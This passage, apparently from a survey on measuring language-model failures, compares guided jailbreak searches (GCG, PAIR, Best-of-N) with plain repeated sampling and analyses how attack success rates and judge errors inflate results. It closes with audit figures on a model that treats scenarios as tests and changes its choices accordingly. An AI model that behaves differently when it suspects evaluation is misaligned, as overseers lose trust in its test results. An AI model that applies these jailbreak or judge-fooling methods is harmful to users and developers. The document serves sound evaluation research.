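*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* provides more direct evidence by testing models on variations of school mathematics problems. The researchers took nine problem templates with gaps for names, objects and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. They sampled several answers to every version and counted a failure if the majority answer was wrong. This removed many one-off mistakes and left the questions a model got wrong repeatedly.

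On some templates, most failures shared a single detail. For the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, 82% of the failures on a problem about juggling balls came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 86% of the failures on a problem about making coffee involved a ratio with one cup of water. The model kept converting cups into teaspoons when it didn't need to. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 81% of the failures on another problem involved an area of 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

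The researchers measured this concentration with the *total variation distance*, which is 0 if failures are spread evenly over the possible values of a gap and approaches 1 if they all share one value out of many. For the most concentrated gap in each of the 17 combinations of model and template, the distance ranged from 0.21 to 0.98, and it was above 0.6 in 13 of them. The lowest distance came from a template on which Gemini failed 2.6% of the time, far more often than on its other templates. The distance can be high by chance when there are few failures, but chance is unlikely to explain one value accounting for more than 80% of them.

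These failures form something like a strip, because they share one value while the rest of the question varies. But they may not be close together by a text distance. Changing 2/7 to 3/7 alters a single character, so the two questions are almost identical by compression distance, yet the model may fail on one and not the other. A more suitable distance would count the template gaps whose values differ, but this is possible only because the researchers wrote the templates and knew what the gaps were. The pattern was weaker for single answers than for majority votes, and a chatbot's users normally see a single answer.

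*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right (2025)* also reports that, for various combinations of model and test set, some labelled groups of questions were large enough and had high enough error rates to count as known failure patterns. These labels could help a tester decide where to look, but a high error rate within a group doesn't show that questions with similar wording fail together.

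There is less evidence on harmful replies. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) mapped prompts on a 25-by-25 grid. One axis showed how indirect the request was, and the other how much authority the writer claimed. A language model placed each prompt on the grid, and two others scored how harmful the reply was. For Llama-3-8B, 370 of the 394 squares the search reached contained a harmful reply, so the failures formed one large region. For GPT-OSS-20B, 146 of 227 squares did, and they formed a patchwork where a small change in the prompt could turn a harmful reply into a safe one. The search found no harmful replies from GPT-5-Mini.

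Three models can produce three very different maps, but the maps probably make failures look more connected than they are. Each square shows only the worst reply the search found there, so a square counts as a failure even if most of its prompts are harmless. The search also created many prompts by altering earlier ones, so variants of one successful prompt could end up in neighbouring squares. And two prompts in the same square may share only their directness and their claim to authority.

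Some evidence for clustering concerns the mistakes rather than the questions that cause them. *RealMath-Eval (2026)* compares the text of mathematical errors made by people and by language models. In an embedding, the models' errors formed tighter and more clearly separated clusters than the people's. A developer might be able to correct many similar errors with one fix, but a tester still wouldn't know which questions would produce them.

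*ProbeLLM* (Huang et al.) found that the wording of a question was not enough to group failures by cause, so it adds the model's answer and the result of checking that answer before calculating the embedding. This places failures with similar causes closer together. It also compares failures at the edge of each cluster with the most similar questions that the model answered correctly, to find where the weakness stops. The method helps explain failures already found, but its embedding distance cannot be used to choose the next test, because the model has not yet answered that question.

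## Whether the search repays its cost

Guided search looks most efficient when testers count only the tests they run, because that count leaves out the work of choosing them. Random testing needed 3,100 times as many simulator runs as Uesato and colleagues' search to make the humanoid fall. With the 70 minutes of training and six minutes of searching included, the search was about 60 times faster. For the driving program, the advantage shrank from 198-fold to about 27-fold. Both speedups are still large, but some other searches lost their whole advantage when researchers timed them.

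### The price of choosing each test

Adaptive random testing requires many distance calculations. With ten candidates for each test, the second test takes ten calculations, the third takes 20 and the thousandth takes almost 10,000. A run of n tests takes about 5n² calculations in total, so a run ten times as long takes 100 times as many.

To measure how long adaptive random testing takes in practice, Arcuri and Briand made 3,727 faulty versions of existing programs by planting small errors automatically, and ran nearly ten trillion tests. One faulty version of a program that classifies triangles failed on about one input in 66,000. *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams* (Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella, 2024) reports that random testing found a failure in 10.3 milliseconds on average, while adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes. The two methods needed about the same number of tests, so the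 extra time brought no benefit. With adaptive random testing, a run of 66,000 tests requires about 22 billion distance calculations.

The method would have lost even if it had halved the number of tests, which is roughly the most that spreading them out can achieve. Suppose a test takes time t, a distance calculation takes time d, and the tester compares k candidates before each test. Random testing needs 1/p tests on average. Adaptive random testing would need half as many, plus about k/(8p²) distance calculations, so it is faster only if

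t > k × d / (4p).

With ten candidates and a failure rate of one in 66,000, the search saves time only if a test takes more than about 165,000 times as long as a distance calculation. Arcuri and Briand thought such a ratio highly unlikely in practice. The required ratio also rises as failures become rarer, so the search is less likely to save time on the rare failures that testers most need help finding.

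Chatbots are slow enough to change this result. For the method to save time on a chatbot that fails once in 100,000 requests, a test must take more than 250,000 times as long as a distance calculation. If generating and judging a reply takes five seconds, each calculation must take less than 20 microseconds. Comparing two stored embeddings could plausibly be that fast, though compressing two texts together would probably take longer. It is more doubtful that any measure of distance predicts chatbot failures well enough to halve the number of tests.

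Meyer, in *Testing insights*, replies to Arcuri and Briand on behalf of a group that had adapted the method to object-oriented programs. The group's version usually needed far fewer tests to find a fault, but it took 1.6 times as long as random testing. Meyer points out that the group had reported this openly, and agrees that time is the right measure. In Meyer's view, testers should judge a strategy by how many faults it finds in a given time, because a clever strategy can take more time to set up than it saves.

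Meyer, however, does not accept the evidence from planted faults. Planted faults tend to be slips, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, that a compiler or a simple test would catch. Meyer doubts that automatic planting produces the interesting faults, which come from errors in a programmer's reasoning, but admits knowing of no good study of the question. Meyer also rejects Arcuri and Briand's claim that all earlier work used simulations or unrealistically high failure rates, because Meyer's group tests only finished software with real faults.

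This objection matters more for the failure rates than for the timing. The number of distance calculations depends on how many tests the tester runs, whether the fault is real or planted. If real faults cause failures more often than planted ones, runs will be shorter and the extra work smaller, but Meyer's own group still lost time on real software.

Biagiola and colleagues tackled the cost directly. Instead of comparing each candidate with every earlier test, their program keeps a running count of how often each pair of neighbouring characters has appeared. It then runs the candidate that would make those counts most even. The work per candidate doesn't depend on the number of earlier tests, so a test needs to take only about ten times as long as one of these calculations, however rare the failure is. (This again assumes ten candidates and half as many tests.)

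One experiment used a small function that checks for palindromes, with a fault planted in it. A repeat of the experiment added a 10-millisecond pause to every test to imitate slower software.

| Failure rate | Method | Tests to first failure | Time | Time with pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Random | 100 | 0.001 s | 1.2 s |
| 1 in 100 | Character counts | 123 | 0.14 s | 2.1 s |
| 1 in 1,000 | Random | 985 | 0.1 s | 13.5 s |
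| 1 in 1,000 | Character counts | 168 | 0.5 s | 3.3 s |
| 1 in 10,000 | Random | 9,542 | 31 s | 616 s |
| 1 in 10,000 | Character counts | 1,051 | 77 s | 40 s |

Without the pauses, random testing was always faster, even when it needed nine times as many tests. With them, search guided by character counts was faster at the two lower failure rates. The timings are rough, because 9,500 pauses of 10 milliseconds add only 95 seconds, yet random testing took almost ten minutes longer than it did without them. Adding only the length of the pauses to the original times would still make the guided search faster at both rates.

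The ninefold reduction in tests exceeds the theoretical limit of two, which can happen when there is a single fault. Biagiola and colleagues also tested six web applications, where each test took seconds and each calculation took milliseconds. In eight hours, their method reached parts of the applications that the other methods missed, on average four times as many as random testing did. But random testing covered slightly more of the two simplest applications. These results measure how much of an application the tests reached, not how many failures they found.

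### What a perfect method could afford

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, calculated how much time an ideal method could spend on each test before random testing became more efficient. They divide a program's inputs into groups in which either every input reveals the same error or none does. Their ideal method tests each group exactly once, in random order, and takes c units of time per test. A random test takes one unit but often lands in a group already tested. The *confidence*, x, is the share of all inputs that are in groups tested at least once.

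Suppose there are k groups of equal size. To reach confidence x, the ideal method needs xk tests, which cost cxk. After n random tests, about e^(−n/k) of the inputs are still in untested groups, so random testing needs about −k × ln(1 − x) tests. The ideal method is therefore faster only if

c < −ln(1 − x) / x.

For 90% confidence, c must be below about 2.6. With 100 groups and c = 2, the ideal method covers 40% of the inputs in the first 80 units of time, while random testing covers 55%. After 160 units, both have covered about 80%.

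If the groups differ in size, random testing takes longer to reach the small ones, so the ideal method can afford to be slower. Böhme and Paul proved that, for any confidence above about 63%, it can be faster only if c is below roughly

1 / (e·x − e·x²),

where e is the constant 2.718, multiplied by x and by x². This gives a limit of 4.1 for 90% confidence. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the ideal method must take less than 41 milliseconds per test. For 99% confidence, the limit is 37.

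A method that meets this limit may still do worse than random sampling. When Böhme and Paul simulated four patterns of group sizes, the ideal method had to take less than about 7 times as long per test as random sampling to beat it at 99% confidence. The limit is even tighter for real methods, because they must work out the groups by analysing the program. They make mistakes, test some groups twice and miss others, and usually take longer to find each new group as fewer remain.

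But the model leaves out the main advantage of guided search, because its ideal method never repeats itself but has no information about which groups contain errors. Uesato and colleagues' predictor identified the most dangerous starting positions, so the limit does not apply to it. The model also assumes that the same input always gives the same result, which is not true of most chatbots. And because confidence is based on the number of inputs covered, testing a group that contains one input in a million adds almost nothing to it, even if that input causes a catastrophe.

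A systematic method can be much slower than random testing and still be worth using to find rare errors. Böhme and Paul describe a program that can follow a million different paths, where only one random input in 100 million would trigger the rarest path. A random tester tries one input every 10 milliseconds for an hour. A tool that follows a new path with every test can cover more paths only if it takes less than about one second per test. Each of its tests has a one-in-a-million chance of following the rarest path, which is 100 times the chance for a random input, so it can take up to 100 times as long.

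A simulation gave a similar result. Most groups contained less than a millionth of the inputs, and random testing found fewer than three of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests. The ideal method could have taken 100 times as long per test and still found about as many errors as random testing.

Random testing finds new groups quickly at first and then slows down, so Böhme and Paul propose a hybrid. The tester starts with random tests, records how long each new group takes to find, and uses these times to predict the wait for the next one. Once the predicted wait exceeds c, the tester switches to the systematic method. If the groups are equal in size and c is 5, the switch comes when random testing has found 80% of them. In the simulations, the hybrid usually beat both methods and otherwise came close to the better one. This assumes that switching takes no time and that the tester can tell which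 group an input belongs to.

### Optimised prompts and plain repetition

The simplest alternative to searching for a language model's failures is to send the same request repeatedly. Hughes and colleagues built an attack on this idea in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). Their program makes up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a harmful request and takes one reply to each. This is random sampling because the program doesn't use earlier replies to choose the next version, but the altered requests look nothing like ordinary use.

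Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, compared the compute needed to improve a prompt with the compute needed to sample more replies. They ran five published search methods on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. They saved the prompt from every step and sampled many replies to each, so they could calculate the result of almost any mix of searching and sampling.

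One search step took as much computation as sampling between 35 and 392 replies from Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the method. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt, took the least computation. GCG, which uses gradients to adjust the end of the prompt, took the equivalent of 92 replies per step. REINFORCE-GCG, a version of GCG that also learns from a judge, took the most. Researchers often run GCG for hundreds of steps and then sample a single reply, and that reply accounts for less than 0.01% of the computation.

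Beyer and colleagues found that stopping the search earlier and sampling more replies could achieve the same attack success rate with as little as a hundredth of the computation. With equal computation, this approach raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. Matching the original results usually took the least computation when 100 to 200 replies were sampled.

Sampling did so well partly because most of the searches barely improved their prompts. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR produced later prompts that were consistently better than the first. PAIR takes a reply at each of its 20 steps, so some of its success may come simply from having 20 tries. GCG worked mainly by making refusals less common. When a model did answer, its answers were usually about as harmful as before.

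The number of replies per request also affected which model looked safer. With one reply, GCG succeeded on 32% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 25% of requests to Gemma 3 1B. With 50 replies, it succeeded on 65% for Llama and 73% for Gemma. Gemma seems more likely to give an occasional very harmful answer among many refusals. The order did not change with another search method, BEAST, where Llama had the higher failure rate in both cases.

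More replies also give the judge more chances to flag one wrongly. Two people checked 400 flagged replies and confirmed 59% of those from single-reply tests and 54% of those that were the only flagged reply among many. Correcting for these errors lowered GCG's success rate with 50 replies on Llama 3.1 8B only from 65% to 62%, because most successes included several flagged replies. But the correction appears to treat the judge's errors as independent. If the judge repeatedly misjudges the same kind of answer, several flags may be little more reliable than one.

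Other results from the same experiments favour search. On Llama 3.1 8B, plain sampling succeeded on 46% of requests with 50 replies and 65% with 1,000. Running 250 steps of GCG first, with a new objective that Beyer and colleagues designed, raised the success rate with 50 replies to 84%. The table compares plain sampling with GCG on all four models. Its ranges cover two settings for the randomness of replies for plain sampling, and the standard and new objectives for GCG.

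| Model | 1,000 plain replies | 250 steps of GCG, then 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61–71% | 79–84% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 45–51% | 79–87% |
| Llama 2 7B with "deep alignment" | 9% | 52–55% |
| Llama 3 8B with "circuit breakers" | 9–13% | 7–11% |

The two columns do not represent equal effort, because 250 steps of GCG take as much compute as sampling 23,000 replies. Beyer and colleagues stopped plain sampling at 1,000 replies, when its success rate was still rising. On Llama 3.1 8B, at the more random setting, the rate was 31% with ten replies, 56% with 100 and 71% with 1,000. It might have come close to 84% with 23,000.

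A very short search appears more efficient. After five steps with the new objective, 50 replies succeeded on 64% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. If those steps took the usual amount of compute, the steps and replies together used about as much as 510 replies, roughly half that of the 1,000 plain replies that succeeded on 65%. With the standard objective, however, five steps brought no improvement over 50 plain replies.

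When plain sampling rarely works, a long search is worth trying but may not do any better. Plain sampling rarely worked on either of the last two models, which have extra defences against attacks. On the Llama 2 model, going from 100 replies to 1,000 raised the success rate only from about 5% to 9%, so even 23,000 replies would probably have fallen far short of GCG's 52–55%. On the model with circuit breakers, GCG used 23 times as much computation as plain sampling and did no better.

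All four models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared guided and independent attempts on a newer model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The attacker, another language model, tried to make the target break its developer's instructions. With the same number of queries, it succeeded more often when it could see the results of its earlier attempts, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

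That comparison used an attacker with no special training. Wallace and colleagues then trained a dedicated attacker, GPT-Red, with as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. That would be too much computing power to use for finding one failure, but OpenAI trains and tests its models with GPT-Red's attacks, so the total is spread over a huge number of them.

Multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker leads the model towards a harmful answer over several messages, raise the same problem of fair comparison. Xiaoxue Yang and colleagues argue in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) that such attacks do little better than retrying a single-message attack many times.

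*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks under the same limits on messages, retries and strategies. The ranking changed substantially, and some attacks lost much of their advantage. Repeatedly sampling from one fixed strategy could work as well as inventing new ones, provided that the attack wrote good prompts and chose well when to retry or start again. The attacks' design still affected their success, and the way they wrote prompts made the most difference. An attack that combined the best parts of two others outperformed both on 19 of 21 models.

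Attacks on the same target can differ widely in how many tokens they use. *OpenRT* (2026) measured the token use of various attacks against GPT-5.2. The lightest used fewer than 200,000 tokens in total, while a middle group used between 1.6 million and 3.3 million, at least eight times as many. Comparing only success rates would hide this difference.

### The break-even point

A simple formula shows when a search is worth its cost. Let one plain sample, including the judge's work, cost 1. If plain samples fail with probability p, finding the first failure costs 1/p on average. Suppose a search costs s to set up and raises the failure rate to q, and each sample taken afterwards costs c. The first failure then costs s + c/q on average, so the search is cheaper if

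s + c/q < 1/p.

In an attack on one particular harmful request, p is the chance that a plain reply to that request is harmful.

For 250 steps of GCG, s is 23,000. If c is 1 and half of the replies to the finished prompt are harmful, c/q adds only 2. The search is therefore worth running only if p is below about one in 23,000. The table shows the same calculation for all five searches, using Beyer and colleagues' step counts.

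| Search | Steps | Cost per step, in replies | Set-up cost | Pays off if p is below about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 20 | 35 | 700 | 1 in 700 |
| BEAST | 40 | 45 | 1,800 | 1 in 1,800 |
| GCG | 250 | 92 | 23,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 322 | 32,200 | 1 in 32,000 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 250 | 392 | 98,000 | 1 in 98,000 |

PAIR can stop as soon as it gets a harmful reply, so it will often cost less than this. Otherwise, the table favours the searches because it assumes that they always succeed. If a search works a fraction r of the time and the tester can keep trying, the average set-up cost rises to s/r. For a request with a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful reply, 250 steps of GCG must succeed more than 23% of the time to cost less than plain sampling. Repeated attempts will not help if a defence blocks the search completely.

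Including the work of judging replies can shift the balance towards search, because plain sampling produces far more replies to judge. Beyer and colleagues' figures cover searching and sampling but not judging. If judging a reply takes as much computation as generating it, each plain sample needs twice the computation. Setting up GCG then takes as much computation as only 11,500 samples, and search uses less computation overall if p is below about one in 11,500. If people have to read every reply, search may be worthwhile even for fairly common failures.

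A search also becomes better value if the tester can use it more than once. To find m failures with the same prompt, the tester pays the set-up cost once, so the condition becomes

s/m + c/q < 1/p.

If the goal is 100 failures rather than one, GCG's threshold rises from one in 23,000 to about one in 230. But 100 harmful replies to the same prompt may all reveal the same weakness, in which case they help a developer little more than a single reply would. Reusing an attacker on new requests or new models is more valuable, if it still works on them.

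Testers rarely know p in advance, but they can borrow the idea behind Böhme and Paul's hybrid. They can take plain samples until the sampling has cost as much as setting up the search would, and start the search only if no sample has failed. If failures are common, testers find one without setting up the search. If failures are rare and the search works, the total cost is at most about twice that of searching straight away.

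Beyer and colleagues' results suggest how much compute could be saved by sampling plain replies first and running GCG only on the requests where sampling fails. Running 250 steps of GCG on all 100 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 replies to each finished prompt, takes as much compute as 2.3 million plain replies. Sampling up to 1,000 plain replies to each request first would take at most 100,000 replies and would succeed on about 65 requests. Running GCG on the other 35 would bring the total to the equivalent of about 900,000 replies, or 40% of the original compute. Beyer and colleagues suggest that future attacks could choose between search and sampling separately for each request, by estimating as they go whether another step or another reply is more likely to succeed.

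## How search inflates reported failure rates

Testers usually report the results of a search as an *attack success rate*, the share of target behaviours for which the search got at least one reply judged a failure within its budget. A target behaviour might be writing a phishing email. Suppose a search makes 1,000 attempts at each of 100 behaviours and gets one harmful reply for each of 60 behaviours and none for the other 40. The attack success rate is 60%, although only 60 of the 100,000 replies, or 0.06%, were harmful. Neither figure is the failure rate in real use, because users don't send the prompts the search wrote.

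### Targets reached, not attempts that worked

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by a group at Microsoft, points out that the attack success rate measures the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that succeed, so a tester can raise it just by allowing more attempts at each goal.

One of the Microsoft researchers' examples is an attack called Generation Exploitation, which changes the settings that control how random a model's replies are. Its developers reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, the gradient-based search. For their own attack, they sampled 392 replies to each request (eight at each of 49 settings) and gave the judge the one that looked most harmful, but for GCG they took only one reply per request. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one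 harmful reply. The Microsoft researchers liken this to comparing the two-year survival rate for one medical treatment with the three-year rate for another.

The Microsoft researchers also measured how often repeating a request, without any attack, produces a harmful reply. An earlier study had tried 17 attack methods on 160 requests, with about 50 attempts per request. On Llama 2 7B, the best method succeeded on 88% of the requests, and most of the others on fewer than 60%. As a baseline, that study sent each unaltered request once and reported a 31% success rate. The Microsoft researchers sent each unaltered request 50 times, at a very random setting, and got at least one reply judged harmful for 83% of them. They used a different judge, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, but most of the best attack's apparent advantage may have come from having 50 tries.

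Many of the 160 requests were also fairly innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were about political activities, and the Microsoft researchers thought that answering one of these would clearly break OpenAI's policy. They thought that answering two others clearly would not, and that the remaining seven were borderline. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as a failure to enforce the policy.

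The main remedy is better reporting. Readers need to know how many attempts the tester made to elicit each behaviour, how often a single attempt worked, and how often the unaltered request worked with the same number of attempts.

### What repetition hides

Repeated attempts also hide how the risk is spread across prompts. Models A and B in the earlier example both failed 1% of the time, but model A always fails on the same prompts, while model B can fail on any. With 50 attempts at each prompt, model A would fail at least once on only 1% of prompts, and model B on 39.5%.

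Real models fall somewhere in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread with a *beta distribution*, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two settings, α and β, and its average is α/(α + β). When the number of attempts, N, is large, the share of prompts broken at least once is approximately

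1 − C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many prompts have almost no chance of failing, so extra attempts achieve little. With α = 0.1, doubling the number of attempts breaks only about 7% of the prompts that are still unbroken.

The table adds an uneven case to the two extremes, with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9. The average failure rate is still 1%, but half of the prompts fail less than once in 15,000 attempts, while about 2% fail more than once in 10 attempts.

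| Spread of risk | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% | 39.5% | 99.996% |
| Uneven | 1% | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| 1% of prompts always fail | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Estimating the failure rate per attempt from the attack success rate is just as unreliable. A tester who sees 16.8% of prompts broken after 50 attempts, and assumes that all prompts are equally risky, will calculate a failure rate of 0.37% per attempt, when the true rate is 1%. In the bottom row, the same calculation gives 0.02%, which is 50 times too low. So an attack success rate can be far higher than the failure rate per attempt and still lead a reader to underestimate the rate per attempt.

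The spread also affects which attack looks stronger. Feng, Liu and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The one that made random changes to the wording did worse with a single attempt but had overtaken the other by the 15th.

The Microsoft group found a similar effect when it varied the randomness of Llama 2's replies. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose steadily with randomness. Although more randomness made many of the riskier requests less likely to succeed, it gave requests that had almost never worked a small chance. That chance was often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

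*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports the same pattern in attacks on leading models. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added. Averaged over all requests, this chance shrinks much more slowly, following a power law, because there is a long tail of requests for which attempts hardly ever succeed. Llama 3 8B lacked this tail, and its average did not follow a power law.

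A tester can avoid the problem by publishing the number of successes and attempts for each prompt. Anyone can then estimate the spread and calculate the result for a different budget. With 100 attempts per request, Feng, Liu and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. But their formula assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't cover a search that learns from earlier attempts. The values of α and β may also change with the attack, model, judge or set of requests.

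### The winner's score

A search usually tries many prompts and reports the best. If the scores contain random error, luck is likely to have raised the winning prompt's score. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when every score is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate of their value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, which overestimates that option's value by 0.85. With 30 such options, the average overestimate is about 2.

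This kind of error occurs in language model testing whenever a tester samples only a few replies per prompt. Suppose a search has produced 100 prompts, each of which gets a harmful reply 10% of the time, and the tester samples 20 replies to each. The most successful prompt will get about six harmful replies on average. The tester will report that this prompt works about 30% of the time, three times the true rate.

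The error is smaller when one option really is better than the rest. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, calculated the expected disappointment for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. It is 0.54 when neighbouring values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. They had originally reported 0.22 for the first case, so the disappointment shrinks more slowly with spacing than they first thought. A search that tries small variations of one successful prompt is close to the worst case, because the variations probably work about equally well.

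The simplest remedy is to retest the winning prompt on fresh replies and report only the new result. In the example, 200 more replies would normally give a rate between 6% and 14%, and would add only a tenth to the 2,000 already sampled. The retest has to match the claim, so if a tester says that a prompt template works on harmful requests in general, it needs new requests as well as new replies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* says that the developers of the GPTFuzzer attack reported their best template's success rate on the same requests they had used to choose it.

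Smith and Winkler instead propose a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what is typical. A tester who expects from experience that prompts of this kind succeed about 10% of the time, with a moderate spread, might add two imaginary harmful replies and 18 imaginary harmless ones to every count. A prompt with six harmful replies out of 20 would then have an estimated rate of 8/40, or 20%. The correction needs no new samples, but its accuracy depends on the assumption about what is typical.

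This is a reason to doubt claims about how often the prompt works, but not the failures themselves. Retesting removes only random error, so if the judge makes the same mistake every time, it will also make it when scoring the fresh replies.

### Errors by the judge

When failures are rare, even a good judge raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 replies, and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. In a million replies, it will flag 100 real failures and about 1,000 harmless replies, so only about 9% of the flagged replies are real failures.

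Repeated attempts make this worse for attack success rates, because a single flag is enough to count a behaviour as a success. If the same judge's errors are independent, a model that never fails would appear to have failed on 63% of behaviours after 1,000 attempts at each, and on practically all of them after 10,000.

A search can raise or lower the share of flags that are real. If it raises the real failure rate to 10% and the judge still wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, more than 99% of the flags are real. But if it learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, most of the flags may be false. Nobody can tell which has happened from the judge's scores alone.

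*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attack methods on four open-weight models and collected replies that an automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. People then checked 6,642 of these replies, rating each from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The raters were fairly strict on the models, counting a reply that tried to help as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't have worked.

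The paper's counts and percentages conflict. It reports 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones, which would make 22% of the flagged replies harmful, but the percentages printed beside those counts put the share at 78%. The lower figure is more likely to be correct, because the researchers also report that ratings became less common toward the harmful end of the scale.

The researchers then gave four other automated judges a selection of these replies, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was below 60%. One of them correctly judged only 45% of the replies that Llama 3.1 8B gave to unaltered requests. Adjusting the threshold for flagging a reply didn't help much, and neither did combining the judges, because on some behaviours they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

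Every reply in the experiment had already been flagged once, which removed the plain refusals that any judge would recognise, so these results don't show that judges are no better than chance in general. But flagged replies are the ones a search reports as successes, and a second automated opinion on them appears to be of little use.

In one comparison, best-of-N sampling, which makes thousands of random changes to a request, had the highest attack success rate. When the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed, best-of-N fell to last place. Human ratings of harmfulness also stayed roughly level as the searches went on, which suggests that later steps were not making flagged replies more harmful. Those steps might still have produced more flagged replies, since the ratings measured only how harmful such replies were.

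The multiplication corrects too harshly when a behaviour has several flagged replies. If each flag has a 22% chance of being a real failure and the errors are independent, a behaviour with ten flags has a 92% chance of at least one real failure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per behaviour instead of stopping at the first. It also recommends using behaviours that are easier to judge. Keeping only the 41 easiest raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%, but a test restricted in this way gives no information about harms that are hard to recognise.

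Attackers can also manipulate judges deliberately. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested language models that score other models' answers and found that attacks could substantially inflate the scores. Judges' robustness to the attacks depended heavily on the choice of model and the wording of its instructions.

Two scoring rules can give very different success rates for the same replies. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, ran a version of GCG on Vicuna 7B with 520 harmful requests. Under a common rule that counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, GCG succeeded on 81% of the requests. It succeeded on 29% when two language models both had to judge a reply harmful. The first rule counts repetitive nonsense and empty outlines as successes.

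The phrase rule can also undercount successes, because a harmful reply may include a legal warning that matches a refusal phrase. The researchers' own attack on a small Qwen model succeeded on 39% of requests by the phrase rule and 73% by the two judges. On Vicuna, the version of GCG they tested led their attack by 81% to 71% under the phrase rule but trailed it by 29% to 79% under the judges. The researchers prefer the judges' verdicts, which rank their own attack higher on Vicuna, though they report that the ranking was the same with either judge alone.

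They also used the phrase rule to decide which requests the attack would retry and showed the two judges only the final replies, so the attack could not adapt to the judges' mistakes.

If people check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged replies, the tester can correct a rate for the judge's errors. Let a be the true rate, T the share of real failures that the judge flags, and F the share of harmless replies that it flags. The reported rate will average

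T × a + F × (1 − a),

so the true rate is

a = (reported rate − F) / (T − F).

This correction works well for common failures but poorly for rare ones. In the example with one failure in 10,000 replies, the reported rate is 0.11%, and false alarms account for 0.10 percentage points of that. If the tester overestimates F by a tenth, the corrected failure rate is zero. For failures that rare, someone has to read the flagged replies.

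### Rates used to compare models

Developers can reply that they use these rates to compare models, not to estimate how often a model will fail. If the testing inflates every model's rate equally, the ranking will still be right.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives two conditions for a sound comparison. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, which rules out comparing one reply with 392. Each rate must also measure its quantity accurately. Using the same procedure for every model doesn't guarantee this accuracy. Suppose two models both fail 50% of the time, and a judge correctly labels 80% of each model's replies. If it flags 76% of the first model's failures and 16% of its harmless replies, that model's reported failure rate is 46%. If it flags 90% and 30% for the second model, the reported rate is 60%.

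Such differences happen in practice. The developers of one attack found that their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. When a simple rule was used to judge responses, the same attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, reversing the models' ranking. Beyer and colleagues found that changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking.

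The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report Anthropic published with the model, contains rates that call for this kind of scrutiny. They come from an automated audit in which one AI model puts another through scenarios designed to bring out misbehaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Anthropic calculated some of them. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal workings reviewed each transcript, a judge scored it from 1 to 10, and the card reports the share that scored 6 or more. On one measure, whether the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, the share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

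The 43% is a share of audit transcripts, so it depends on which scenarios the audit contains and doesn't directly measure the share of users' conversations that show the behaviour. The same figure could also result from some scenarios triggering the behaviour every time or from all of them triggering it occasionally. Rerunning each scenario several times would distinguish these two cases.

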